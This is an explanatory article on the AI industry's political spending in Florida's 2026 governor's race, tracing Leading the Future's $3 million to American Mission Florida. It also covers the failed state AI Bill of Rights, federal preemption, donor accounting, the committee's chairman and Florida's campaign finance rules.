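# American Mission Florida: how AI industry money supported Byron Donalds' campaign for governor

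## The Florida governor's race and the dispute over state AI laws

American Mission Florida is a political committee that paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, in Florida's 2026 election for governor. The committee formed in February 2026, with Sarasota County property appraiser Bill Furst as chairman. On March 4 it received $3 million from Leading the Future, a national group that favors light regulation of artificial intelligence, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). Leading the Future's main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Donalds won the Republican nomination in August and the governorship on November 3.

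The AI industry's money arrived while Republicans were arguing over whether states should regulate AI. Florida's outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted the state to do so and spent the winter and spring of 2026 trying to get a law through a legislature that his own party controls. President Donald Trump wanted a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. DeSantis' successor would have to decide whether to take a side.

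### The candidates

Term limits kept DeSantis off the ballot. Donalds, who is 47 and represented part of southwest Florida's Gulf Coast, received Trump's endorsement early and remained the front-runner throughout. His campaign had raised $50 million by February, NBC News reported in *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*. He promised tax cuts, an overhaul of the state's insurance rules and clearer healthcare prices.

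Donalds' best-known opponents in the primary were Jay Collins, DeSantis' lieutenant governor, and James Fishback, an investor new to politics. Donalds beat both, along with several others, and WLRN's *Byron Donalds coasts to victory in Republican gubernatorial primary* presented the November election as a test of Trump's hold on the state. The Democrats nominated David Jolly, a former Republican congressman who had become an independent and then a Democrat. No Democrat had won the office since Lawton Chiles in 1994, and Trump had carried Florida by 13.1 points in 2024. Donalds' lead in late polls was smaller, at 4 to 6 points, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026).

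AI came up in the campaign mostly in arguments over data centers, the large computing sites that use a lot of electricity and water. Some of Donalds' Republican rivals accused him of being too friendly to data centers, and he answered with an advertisement promising to block any that failed to protect residents and their bills. He encouraged both sides of the separate dispute over who should regulate AI.

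### Super PACs, state committees and nonprofits

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a federal committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them. American Mission Florida is a Florida political committee, so it registers under state law, may take contributions of any size, and must report its donors and spending to the state. An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate's campaign.

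Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) describes Public First Action as a dark-money nonprofit, a group that can spend on politics without publicly naming its donors. The AI company Anthropic backs Public First Action, which favors stronger safeguards. From mid-July, it too was advertising for Donalds.

### DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis announced his plan on December 4, 2025. The version described in the Governor's Press Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) would have let parents read their children's conversations with chatbots, stopped companies from offering licensed therapy through AI, and barred insurers from denying claims based only on an AI system's output. A companion proposal on data centers would have kept utilities from charging residents more to support them.

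Senator Tom Leek, a Republican, filed the AI part on December 22 as Senate Bill 482. By the time the Senate voted on it, the bill dealt above all with chatbots and children. Its main target was the companion chatbot, a program that imitates a friend or confidant. The Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release, sets out the chief provisions:

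- A minor would need a parent's consent to hold an account on a companion chatbot platform, and the parent would get certain controls over the account.
- Operators of most chatbots would have to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least once an hour after that, that they were not talking to a human.
- AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they had removed whatever identified the user or federal law allowed it.
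- Nobody could use an AI-generated likeness of a person in advertising or trade without that person's consent.
- Schools could not give pupils AI teaching tools before sixth grade, with exceptions for supervised use, translation and disability, and parents could opt their children out.

The bill also limited government contracts with AI suppliers tied to countries such as China and Russia. A company that broke the rules would have 45 days to fix the violation. Caputo (2026) reported in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* that the company could be fined $50,000 after that, or sooner if the attorney general considered the violation serious enough.

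Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah already required some disclosure when consumers deal with an AI system, and California had passed a chatbot law, according to the Florida Senate staff's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (April 2026). Florida's bill was stricter than California's law on reminders, because it would have required hourly notices to users of any age, while California requires them every three hours and only for minors.

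Two Senate committees approved the bill 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on March 4, 2026. The legislative history in the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) ends on March 13 with the entry "Died in Messages", which means that the House received the bill but never took it up. Two related House bills died in subcommittees the same day.

On the day of the Senate vote, House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican from Miami, explained his position to reporters, saying the House and the White House agreed that AI was a matter for the federal government. NBC News, citing an unnamed source, reported that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and former administration official Taylor Budowich had both told state officials that they opposed DeSantis' plan.

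Perez and DeSantis had also feuded since Perez became speaker, and the House had stopped giving the governor whatever he asked for. It is hard to tell how much of the refusal came from principle and how much from the feud, since both were reasons to refuse. Perez made the same argument about federal responsibility from March through April, which is some evidence that he meant it.

March 4 was also the day Leading the Future gave American Mission Florida its $3 million. The shared date doesn't prove that the money stopped the bill, and the sequence of events makes that less likely. By the time NBC News reported the plan to support Donalds in February, the House had already gone half the session without hearing the AI bills. The money also went into a governor's race, not to the House members who were holding the bill.

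Florida's constitution lets a governor call the legislature into special session and set its agenda, and DeSantis used this power to try again. He had already called a session for April to redraw the state's congressional districts. In an April 15 proclamation, DeSantis (2026) added AI and vaccine exemptions to the agenda and moved the opening to April 28. About a week before the session, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reports that DeSantis publicly cited the case and predicted that voters would ask lawmakers why they had sided with big technology companies.

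Minutes after the House opened, Perez told members that no House member had filed a bill on AI or vaccines, so the House would take up neither, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). The Senate still passed the AI bill, now numbered SB 2-D, by 37–1. The House sent it to a subcommittee, where it died the next day.

The only recorded vote against the bill in that session came from Senator Erin Grall, a Republican who wanted more regulation. She objected that the bill gave individuals no right to sue companies and that its opt-out for parents was too permissive. In the debate, she argued that lawmakers had lulled parents into thinking their children were safe (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). No senator openly defended the industry's position in the vote, but it prevailed because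 the House never voted on the bill.

One part of the governor's December program did pass. In the regular session, both chambers approved a separate measure that, among other things, requires companies building very large data centers to pay for their own electric and water utilities.

### The fight over preemption in Washington

Perez's argument relied on federal preemption, the principle that a national law can override state laws on the same subject, but no such national law existed in 2026.

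In 2025 the House passed a version of Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban after members of both parties opposed it. When Leading the Future launched that August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ban. The group's leaders complained of people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". Without the ban, each state could pass its own AI laws, which gave the industry a reason to care who ran the states.

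Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, one week after DeSantis announced his proposal. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to review those laws and publish the results. He also took steps to cut off some federal funds, including money for high-speed internet, from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. He instructed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that force a model to alter truthful output.

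These measures put pressure on states but leave their laws in force. WLRN overstated the order by describing it as preempting most state restrictions on AI; WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) draws the distinction correctly. Florida could still have enacted SB 482 after the order, at the risk of a lawsuit or a loss of funds. The order also called for a recommendation to Congress on a uniform national policy that had to protect children. Protecting children was also DeSantis' stated aim, and Perez granted that the governor was "not wrong" to want it. The two disagreed over who should act and how long a state should wait.

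The argument for waiting for Congress is that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies and that AI bears on national security, which Perez called "bigger than just one state". The objection is that Congress might never act. Anna Eskamani, a Democrat in the Florida House, predicted in April that it would not, partly because of the influence of technology companies and the White House.

Events since then have mostly favored Eskamani. The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that on June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. In exchange, the leading AI companies would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the plan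 within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times described the override as applying to state laws on AI *development*. If that is correct, the draft might not have affected a law like SB 482, which mostly governed how chatbots interact with users.

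By September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The dispute over state AI laws was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy group led by Alan Butler, had contested every federal move to preempt those laws since December 2025.

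### What a governor can do about it

While Congress hesitates, states decide much of how AI is regulated, and a Florida governor can influence state law in several ways. DeSantis proposed AI legislation and, when the House ignored it, put it on the agenda of a special session. Both attempts failed because a governor can call legislators into session and choose the subject but cannot make them vote.

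A governor has more power to block a bill than to pass one, because a vetoed bill becomes law only if each chamber overrides the veto by a two-thirds vote. This makes the office more useful to opponents of state regulation than to supporters. DeSantis could not force a law through a reluctant House, but a successor who shared Trump's view could veto one that both chambers had passed. The legislature could still override that veto. SB 482 cleared the Senate with far more than two-thirds of the vote, but the House never voted on it, so nobody knows what the House would have done.

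In April, House leaders left open the possibility of returning to AI legislation. The Miami Herald reported that the state would have to act if Congress failed to, and that the job would fall to the next speaker, Sam Garrison. Garrison sided with Perez at the time and hoped that Washington would take the lead. When he became speaker in November, he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. He and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, both listed AI among their priorities for the next two years.

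The chamber that stopped DeSantis' bill twice may therefore be ready to pass its own. Donalds takes office on January 5, 2027, and would decide whether to sign or veto it.

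## From the donors to the Florida committee

Leading the Future collected $75.1 million in donations for the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, the married couple Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million between them, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. American Mission Florida received $3 million from Leading the Future in March 2026. Leading the Future reports its finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so anyone can check how much money it had at the time and who had given it.

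### A network on the crypto industry's pattern

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on August 15, 2025, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, filed with the FEC in May. Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework for AI that creates jobs and protects users.

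The founders had a recent example to copy in Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars on elections in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving generously to allies and possible allies in both parties. Such a fund can also influence politicians it spends nothing on, since they know it could pay for advertisements against them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study that argues for tighter limits on political money, concludes that AI's biggest donors are following the crypto plan closely. The two networks share a strategist, according to *Leading the Future*, a profile of the group by Citation Needed, a project that tracks industry money in politics.

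Leading the Future mainly funds two affiliated super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. They pay for the advertisements, and as of late April 2026 Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own. Splitting the work by party lets the same donors support both sides without Republican candidates having to accept help from a group that also backs Democrats. In 2026 the network added a third super PAC, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favor data centers and began advertising only in mid-October.

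It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors. When the nonprofit started in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

The three affiliated super PACs have spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races, by Citation Needed's count. They spent the most, $8.2 million, against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports AI regulation and lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The total excludes the Florida money because American Mission Florida reports its spending to the state.

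American Mission Florida is a state committee, legally separate from the similarly named super PAC American Mission. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called it a subsidiary super PAC when the first federal record of it appeared in April. "Subsidiary" describes its finances more accurately than its legal status, since Leading the Future was its only donor at that point.

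### The report for January to March 2026

The $3 million appears in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter. The whole quarter comes down to a few entries:

| Date | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Cash in hand | $39,271,172 |
| February 11 | From a16z Capital Management, Andreessen Horowitz's management company | +$25,000,000 |
| February 24 | To American Mission | −$5,000,000 |
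| February 24 | To Think Big | −$5,000,000 |
| March 4 | To American Mission Florida | −$3,000,000 |
| January–March | Bank interest | +$225,222 |
| January–March | Operating costs | −$351,524 |
| March 31 | Cash in hand | $51,144,870 |

The form has one line for contributions to federal candidates and committees and another for "other disbursements", which include donations outside the federal system. Leading the Future reported its payments to American Mission and Think Big on the federal line. It reported the Florida payment under "other disbursements" and described it as a contribution to a non-federal committee. The FEC's records don't show where the money went after that.

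Most of the operating costs, about $279,000, went to a Nevada company called Prusik Partners for consulting, legal fees and similar services. The Tech Oversight Project complained that paying through Prusik hides which consultants do the work.

### Counting Andreessen Horowitz's money twice

The report lists Andreessen Horowitz's February gift in three entries. The first is $25 million from the management company, and the next two put $12.5 million each beside the names of the firm's founders, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen. A reader who adds all three gets $50 million.

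The correct figure is $25 million. Both of the smaller entries are marked "partnership attribution", which means they divide the firm's gift between its partners, as federal rules require, and are not additional money. Leading the Future's total contributions for the quarter, listed in the same report as $25 million, confirm this. The firm's first gift, in August 2025, is recorded the same way, as three entries.

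Campaign Legal Center's complaint counts $50 million twice in putting the donors' total at more than $125 million. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. Removing the duplicate leaves the $75.1 million that Leading the Future reported. The error doesn't affect the complaint's main charge, that American Mission and Think Big concealed whom they were paying. The complaint makes no charge against American Mission Florida or its chairman, Bill Furst.

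Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026) now has an editor's note explaining that the entries for the firm and its founders describe the same donation.

Transfers within the network can inflate totals too. Citation Needed gives a combined figure of $80.8 million for the network, but the donors it lists gave only about $75.9 million. The difference is close to $5 million, the size of each payment that Leading the Future made to Think Big in December and February. Most likely, the combined figure includes one of those payments as new money.

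### Why the network claimed $140 million

In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Its federal filings at the time totaled about $75 million.

The two figures differ partly because the announcement covered the whole network, including Build American AI, whose donors are secret. The super PACs' other known donations are small. Ron Conway, a technology investor, gave $500,000, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000. Even with those included, the disclosed total is $64 million short of the claim.

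The network also seems to have counted pledges as money raised. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported on August 26, 2025, that the new group had amassed $100 million, but it had received $25.1 million by then, all of it on August 22. The $100 million total would fit $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans. Leading the Future did say that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

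The Brockmans never gave the second $25 million they had pledged. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more. If the $140 million included this pledge, about $39 million remains unexplained. Some or all of that could be money given to Build American AI, but public filings don't show whether it was. The Tech Oversight Project similarly asked whether Andreessen Horowitz's February gift was new money or payment of an earlier commitment.

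American Mission Florida's $3 million came from Leading the Future's own account. Up to the date of that transfer, Leading the Future reported no income except bank interest and donations from Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity. It gave $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI in October 2025 and reported receiving nothing back. The nonprofit's secret donors therefore did not pay for the Florida transfer.

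### How much of the $3 million was the Brockmans'?

Suncoast Searchlight reported that Furst's committee had moved millions of dollars from wealthy supporters of AI, including OpenAI co-founder Brockman, to Donalds' candidacy. Calculating Brockman's share requires some assumptions because Leading the Future kept no public record of where each donor's money went.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the last months of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million and Perplexity $100,000 on August 22. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, so the couple provided $25 million of the $50.1 million total, just under half. Leading the Future spent $11 million of the total by the end of the year, including $5 million each for American Mission and Think Big.

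One way to divide the $3 million is to treat the account as a mixture, so that every payment uses each donor's money in proportion to what remains. On January 1 the account held $39.3 million, including about $19.5 million from the Brockmans. Andreessen Horowitz's February gift raised the balance to about $64.3 million and cut the Brockmans' share to roughly 30%. The February 24 payments reduced each donor's money proportionally, so the Brockmans' share was still roughly 30% on March 4, which makes their part of the $3 million about $0.9 million.

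Other rules give other answers:

| Rule for spending the money | Source of the $3 million | The Brockmans' part |
|---|---|---|
| All donors in proportion | The whole balance | About $0.9 million |
| All 2025 donations, pooled, before any from 2026 | Half Andreessen Horowitz, half the Brockmans | About $1.5 million |
| Oldest donation first | The donations of August 22, 2025 | Nothing |
| Newest donation first | Andreessen Horowitz's donation of February 2026 | Nothing |

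Under the "oldest donation first" rule, none of the Florida payment would have come from the Brockmans, even though they gave in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity had given $25.1 million in August, three weeks before the Brockmans, so that money would be spent first. Leading the Future had spent about $21.2 million by March 4, and the Florida payment brought the total to $24.2 million. The August donations would have covered all of it, with nearly $1 million left over.

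Proportional shares are the most natural choice for a mixed account, but the $0.9 million figure still depends on that convention. The couple gave equal amounts, so Greg Brockman's own share would be about $450,000. Suncoast Searchlight's sentence is accurate if it means that he was one of several donors to the fund behind the committee, but not if it means that he personally provided millions for Donalds, since none of these rules attributes more than $1.5 million to the couple. The money paid for advertisements and did not go to Donalds' campaign.

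Andreessen Horowitz's share of the $3 million is easier to establish. It is about half under the rule that attributes the least to the firm, and nearly all under two of the others. Leading the Future could have made the payment without the Brockmans' money, since it had about $54 million just before the transfer and would still have had about $29 million if they had given nothing.

### Brockman's money and OpenAI's

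Leading the Future's filings list Greg and Anna Brockman as individual donors and OpenAI as Greg's employer, but they do not list OpenAI as a donor. Some early coverage did not make this distinction, and the summary of Moore's article named OpenAI itself as a source of the $100 million. Greg Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity. Shortly before he told staff he would not give again, OpenAI published a statement that "no outside political group" speaks for the company.

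Many people at OpenAI found the distinction hard to accept. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was one of the group's two main funders, and OpenAI's head of global affairs had helped start it. According to Stan, employees criticized the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Brockman told colleagues that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions, but Stan's account does not specify which ones, so the remark does not show what he thought about Florida.

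### Transfers after March

Leading the Future had promised $5 million to help Donalds, so $2 million was outstanding after the $3 million payment in March. Suncoast Searchlight found in April that the $3 million was still the committee's only funding. When Jacksonville Today published its article on AI money in Florida in July, Leading the Future had not answered a question about the remaining $2 million.

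Leading the Future's accounts for April to June make a second large payment to the Florida committee very unlikely in those months. The super PAC sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission and finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had started April with $51.1 million, so the two transfers account for the entire fall in its balance. To send Florida another $2 million, it would have needed about that much in new donations, but its fundraising total for the election cycle is no higher than it was in March.

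What happened after June is less certain. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future received no donations from July through September, though the network still had more than $20 million, enough to cover the missing $2 million. But Insurance Journal reported in mid-August that Leading the Future's side had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, which the original $3 million could cover without a second payment.

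News coverage through October describes no second transfer to Florida, but most of it dealt with congressional races and could have missed one. American Mission Florida could also have received gifts from other donors after April. Its state filings would show them.

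## The committee's chairman, its address and Florida's disclosure rules

On April 17, 2026, Suncoast Searchlight, a nonprofit newsroom that covers Sarasota, Manatee and DeSoto counties, published an investigation of American Mission Florida and its chairman, Bill Furst, reporting that the committee had listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. Reporter Christian Casale used public documents, including the registration papers the committee filed with the state in February, federal campaign finance reports and Furst's ethics disclosure forms. Furst, Leading the Future and Donalds' campaign spokeswoman did not respond to requests for comment.

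No published report accuses Furst or the committee of breaking the law. But the article raised the questions of why a county official was chairing a committee funded by AI investors, and whether voters who saw the committee's advertisements could tell who had paid for them.

### Bill Furst

A Florida property appraiser decides what each property in the county is worth for tax purposes and keeps the tax roll, the official list of those values. The job does not involve regulating AI.

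Furst, a Republican, won the office in 2008 and took it up in 2009. Voters have re-elected him four times, according to the Sarasota County Property Appraiser's official biography. Florida Politics' *Four Sarasota County constitutional officers win reelection unopposed* reported that he had no opponent in 2020. He has worked in real estate for more than 50 years, starting as an appraiser in Coral Gables. He is a past president of the Realtor Association of Sarasota and Manatee and has sat on the boards of the state and national Realtors' associations. He resigned as vice chairman of the county planning commission when he first ran for appraiser.

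Furst's known political activity is mostly local. In 2018 he backed a Republican candidate for the state House, praising his "conservative principles", according to Florida Politics' *Bill Furst endorses Tommy Gregory for HD 73*. He later endorsed another Sarasota Republican, Donna Barcomb, in a different House district. Such endorsements are routine for a county official and fit Suncoast Searchlight's description of Furst as neither a major donor nor known to be closely involved in campaigns.

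Suncoast Searchlight found nothing in Furst's ethics disclosures to indicate close ties to the AI industry. American Mission Florida also appeared to be the only political committee he chaired. The disclosures cover an official's finances, so they are useful evidence of whether he had a stake in an AI company, but not of how he came to chair the committee. Suncoast Searchlight concluded that it was unclear why he became chairman, and he does not appear to have explained it in later coverage.

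It is also unclear how much work Furst did. Under the Florida Division of Elections' *Political Committee Handbook* (2026), the state's guide to campaign finance law, a committee's chairman and treasurer must both certify that each financial report is correct, but only the treasurer or a deputy treasurer may sign checks. Being chairman doesn't show that Furst raised the money, chose the advertisements or approved the payments. The Suncoast Searchlight headline that described him as "moving millions" is fair shorthand for what his committee did.

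Furst is the only officer the article names. Florida requires every committee to appoint a treasurer when it registers, so the state has the treasurer's name on file. Other documents name the treasurers of three federal groups in the network. Britney Gonzalez signed Leading the Future's report for early 2026 as treasurer, and Campaign Legal Center's complaint also names her as treasurer of American Mission. The complaint lists Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, as treasurer of Think Big.

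### The address in Tallahassee

Leading the Future's report gives American Mission Florida's address as 2241 North Monroe Street, Number 1221. UPS lists a shipping counter at the same street address, inside a Staples store.

Number 1221 is probably a rented mailbox. The USPS guide *Commercial Mail Receiving Agency (CMRA)* explains that private businesses can accept mail for their customers and either hold it in a private mailbox or forward it. UPS advertises shipping, package drop-off and packing supplies at the Staples counter, which doesn't settle whether the store also rents mailboxes. The mailbox is an inference from the number, but it is hard to think of another reason for a single shop to have a "Number 1221".

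Other groups in the network have similar addresses. Leading the Future uses "Num 1333" on a parkway in Henderson, Nevada, and Think Big uses "#1209" on a street in Reno. American Mission's address, also in Henderson, includes "PMB 2001", the Postal Service's abbreviation for a private mailbox followed by a number. These examples suggest that the Florida address was normal for this network, but they don't show how common such addresses are among Florida's political committees. There seems to be no published count.

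A committee that mainly buys advertisements has little need for an office, but Florida requires every committee to keep a registered office in the state and a registered agent, a person or company that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The state must cancel the registration of any committee that fails to do this, and having no physical office space or hours of operation counts as a failure. Committees appoint their agent on a separate form from the main registration, so the Staples address doesn't show where American Mission Florida's registered office was, and it isn't evidence that the committee lacked one.

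### What Florida requires of a committee

Chapter 106 of the Florida Statutes governs money in state and local elections. An organization or a group of two or more people becomes a political committee once it raises or spends more than $500 in a calendar year to urge people to vote for or against a candidate. It then has ten days to register, which is free. The registration papers include a statement of organization and forms that name the committee's treasurer, bank and registered agent. Committees involved in statewide races file with the Division of Elections.

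Leading the Future could have bought the advertisements itself, but it would probably have had to register in Florida anyway, because a super PAC that spent more than $500 urging Floridians to elect Donalds would appear to meet the state's definition of a political committee. It would then have needed a separate bank account for its Florida money, since a Florida committee may not mix its funds with money for elections elsewhere.

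Giving to a separate committee was simpler. According to the Florida Division of Elections, a federal political committee can give any amount to a Florida committee without registering in the state, as long as its own donors did not give to influence Florida elections. Leading the Future's donors gave to a national fund, and nobody has reported that any of them intended the money for Florida.

The limits on donations also favor separate committees. A political committee may give a candidate for governor up to $3,000 for the primary and $3,000 for the general election, or $6,000 in total. Donors may give unlimited amounts to a committee that supports candidates, and such committees may give unlimited amounts to each other. The $3 million that American Mission Florida received was 500 times what a committee could have given Donalds directly.

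Florida lets these committees accept unlimited donations but requires them to report often. Committees normally report ten days after the end of each quarter. In 2026, committees that file with the state had to report weekly from June 19, 60 days before the primary, until October 30. They also had to report contributions daily from October 24 to October 29. If a donation arrives less than five days before an election, the committee can't spend it until afterward unless it discloses the donation first.

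The treasurer must record each donation or payment within two days and keep the accounts for at least two years after the election. State officials may inspect them. Reports filed with the Division count as statements under oath by both the chairman and the treasurer, and either commits a misdemeanor by certifying a report they know is false. Furst is therefore legally responsible for the accuracy of the committee's reports, even if he does little of its other work.

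A late report costs a committee $50 a day for the first three days and $500 a day after that, up to a quarter of what it raised or spent in the period, whichever is larger. For the last report before an election, the fine is $500 a day from the start. Anyone who knows of a violation can file a sworn complaint with the Florida Elections Commission. The governor appoints the commission's nine members from lists that legislative leaders provide.

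### When an advertisement counts as a contribution

A committee can spend as much as it likes on advertisements for a candidate if it acts independently. If it works with the candidate, Florida treats the cost as an in-kind contribution, meaning a gift of goods or services instead of cash, and the $3,000 limit applies. Among other things, a committee loses its independence if it:

- communicates with the candidate, the campaign or the campaign's consultants about the advertisement or how to pay for it;
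- pays for the advertisement at the campaign's request or suggestion, or under any understanding with the campaign;
- republishes material that the campaign prepared;
- plans or pays for the advertisement using information that the campaign has given it about its needs or strategy;
- hires someone who is also working on the candidate's election, once the deadline to qualify for the ballot has passed.

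These rules cover consultants and advertising agencies as well as the candidate, so a committee can't avoid them by dealing only with campaign staff. No published report alleges that American Mission Florida coordinated its advertisements with Donalds.

Florida makes a large exception for "electioneering communications". A committee may plan these advertisements with the candidate they identify, and the cost doesn't count as a contribution. The advertisements amount to an appeal to vote for or against that candidate but avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "elect". To qualify, an advertisement must reach the candidate's voters in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election.

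Whether a committee may discuss an advertisement with a campaign can therefore depend on the advertisement's exact wording and on when it runs. In 2026 the exception was available only from July 19 until the August 18 primary and from September 4 until the general election. It could not have covered an advertisement that ran in March, when American Mission Florida started paying for its pro-Donalds campaign.

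### How hard was the money to trace?

Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Suncoast Searchlight that committees often pass money among themselves to obscure which donors support which candidates. Jewett called this, "in some ways", a form of political money laundering. The phrase is figurative, since criminal money laundering hides the proceeds of crime and nobody has suggested that this money came from crime. Jewett was describing a general practice, which American Mission Florida fits only in part.

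Little suggests that Leading the Future wanted to hide its support for Donalds. It had announced its plans, and it reported the payment under the Florida committee's name. Florida's registration rules are also an ordinary reason to use a separate committee.

Anyone who knew which records to check could easily trace the money. Florida committees must report the name and address of every committee that gives them money, along with the date and amount, so the state's records should lead to Leading the Future, whose federal reports list its donors. A search could also start with the federal report that lists the $3 million, which identifies both the giver and the recipient.

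Other donations are much harder to trace. In a complaint to federal regulators, Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that a limited liability company had hidden the true sources of $125,000 given to two super PACs. If so, the super PACs' reports named the company but not the people who supplied the money, and readers had no further report to check. American Mission Florida's donor, by contrast, was a super PAC that discloses its own donors.

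Florida law forbids giving money in someone else's name or "earmarking" a contribution, which means sending it to a chosen recipient through an intermediary. These rules don't stop a donor from giving to a general fund whose managers later decide to support a Florida candidate, so long chains of committees can be legal. Jewett's warning applies best to those chains, because each extra committee adds another set of reports to find and pools the money again, which makes a particular donor harder to trace.

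The state report covering the March 4 payment was due on April 10, and Leading the Future filed its federal report on April 15. A Floridian could therefore have seen an advertisement from the committee up to 37 days before either report listed the money behind it. Weekly reports in the summer and fall made later delays much shorter.

Most voters don't look up campaign finance reports, and Jewett's criticism is stronger in their case. An independent advertisement for a candidate must give the name and address of the committee that paid for it and state that the committee acted independently of any candidate, but it doesn't have to name the committee's donors. A viewer would have seen the name "American Mission Florida", and perhaps the address on North Monroe Street, but nothing showing that the money came from a national group trying to influence AI policy.

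A rule that made advertisements name a committee's largest donor would have helped only a little. The ads would have named Leading the Future, which doesn't mention AI in its name either, so a voter would still have needed to look up who funded the super PAC. The reports are also easy to misread. An early version of Suncoast Searchlight's article counted Andreessen Horowitz's donation twice.

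## What the committee's money bought

By June 2026, American Mission Florida appears to have paid about $2.25 million to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group, for ads supporting Donalds. That was three-quarters of the $3 million the committee had received and less than half of the $5 million Leading the Future had said it would spend on the race. The ads promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI.

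### The pledge and the spending

Leading the Future announced its $5 million plan for Florida, its first state race, in February, before it had booked any airtime. Zac Moffatt, one of the group's leaders, told NBC News that some of the money would pay for a "long-term, educational effort around the benefits of AI," so the plan covered more than advertisements for Donalds. The announcement didn't commit all $5 million to Furst's committee. Leading the Future could have spent the missing $2 million through another part of its network, such as the nonprofit Build American AI, but nobody has reported that it did.

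Several figures for the group's support of Donalds have since appeared in news stories and public records, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 million | February 2026 | Leading the Future's planned spending |
| $3 million | March 4 | Its payment to American Mission Florida |
| $2 million | March | The committee's first reported advertising purchase |
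| $2,251,166 | By June | Payments to Summit Ridge from Florida campaigns and committees |
| More than $2 million | Mid-August | An advertising tracker's count of spending on pro-Donalds ads |

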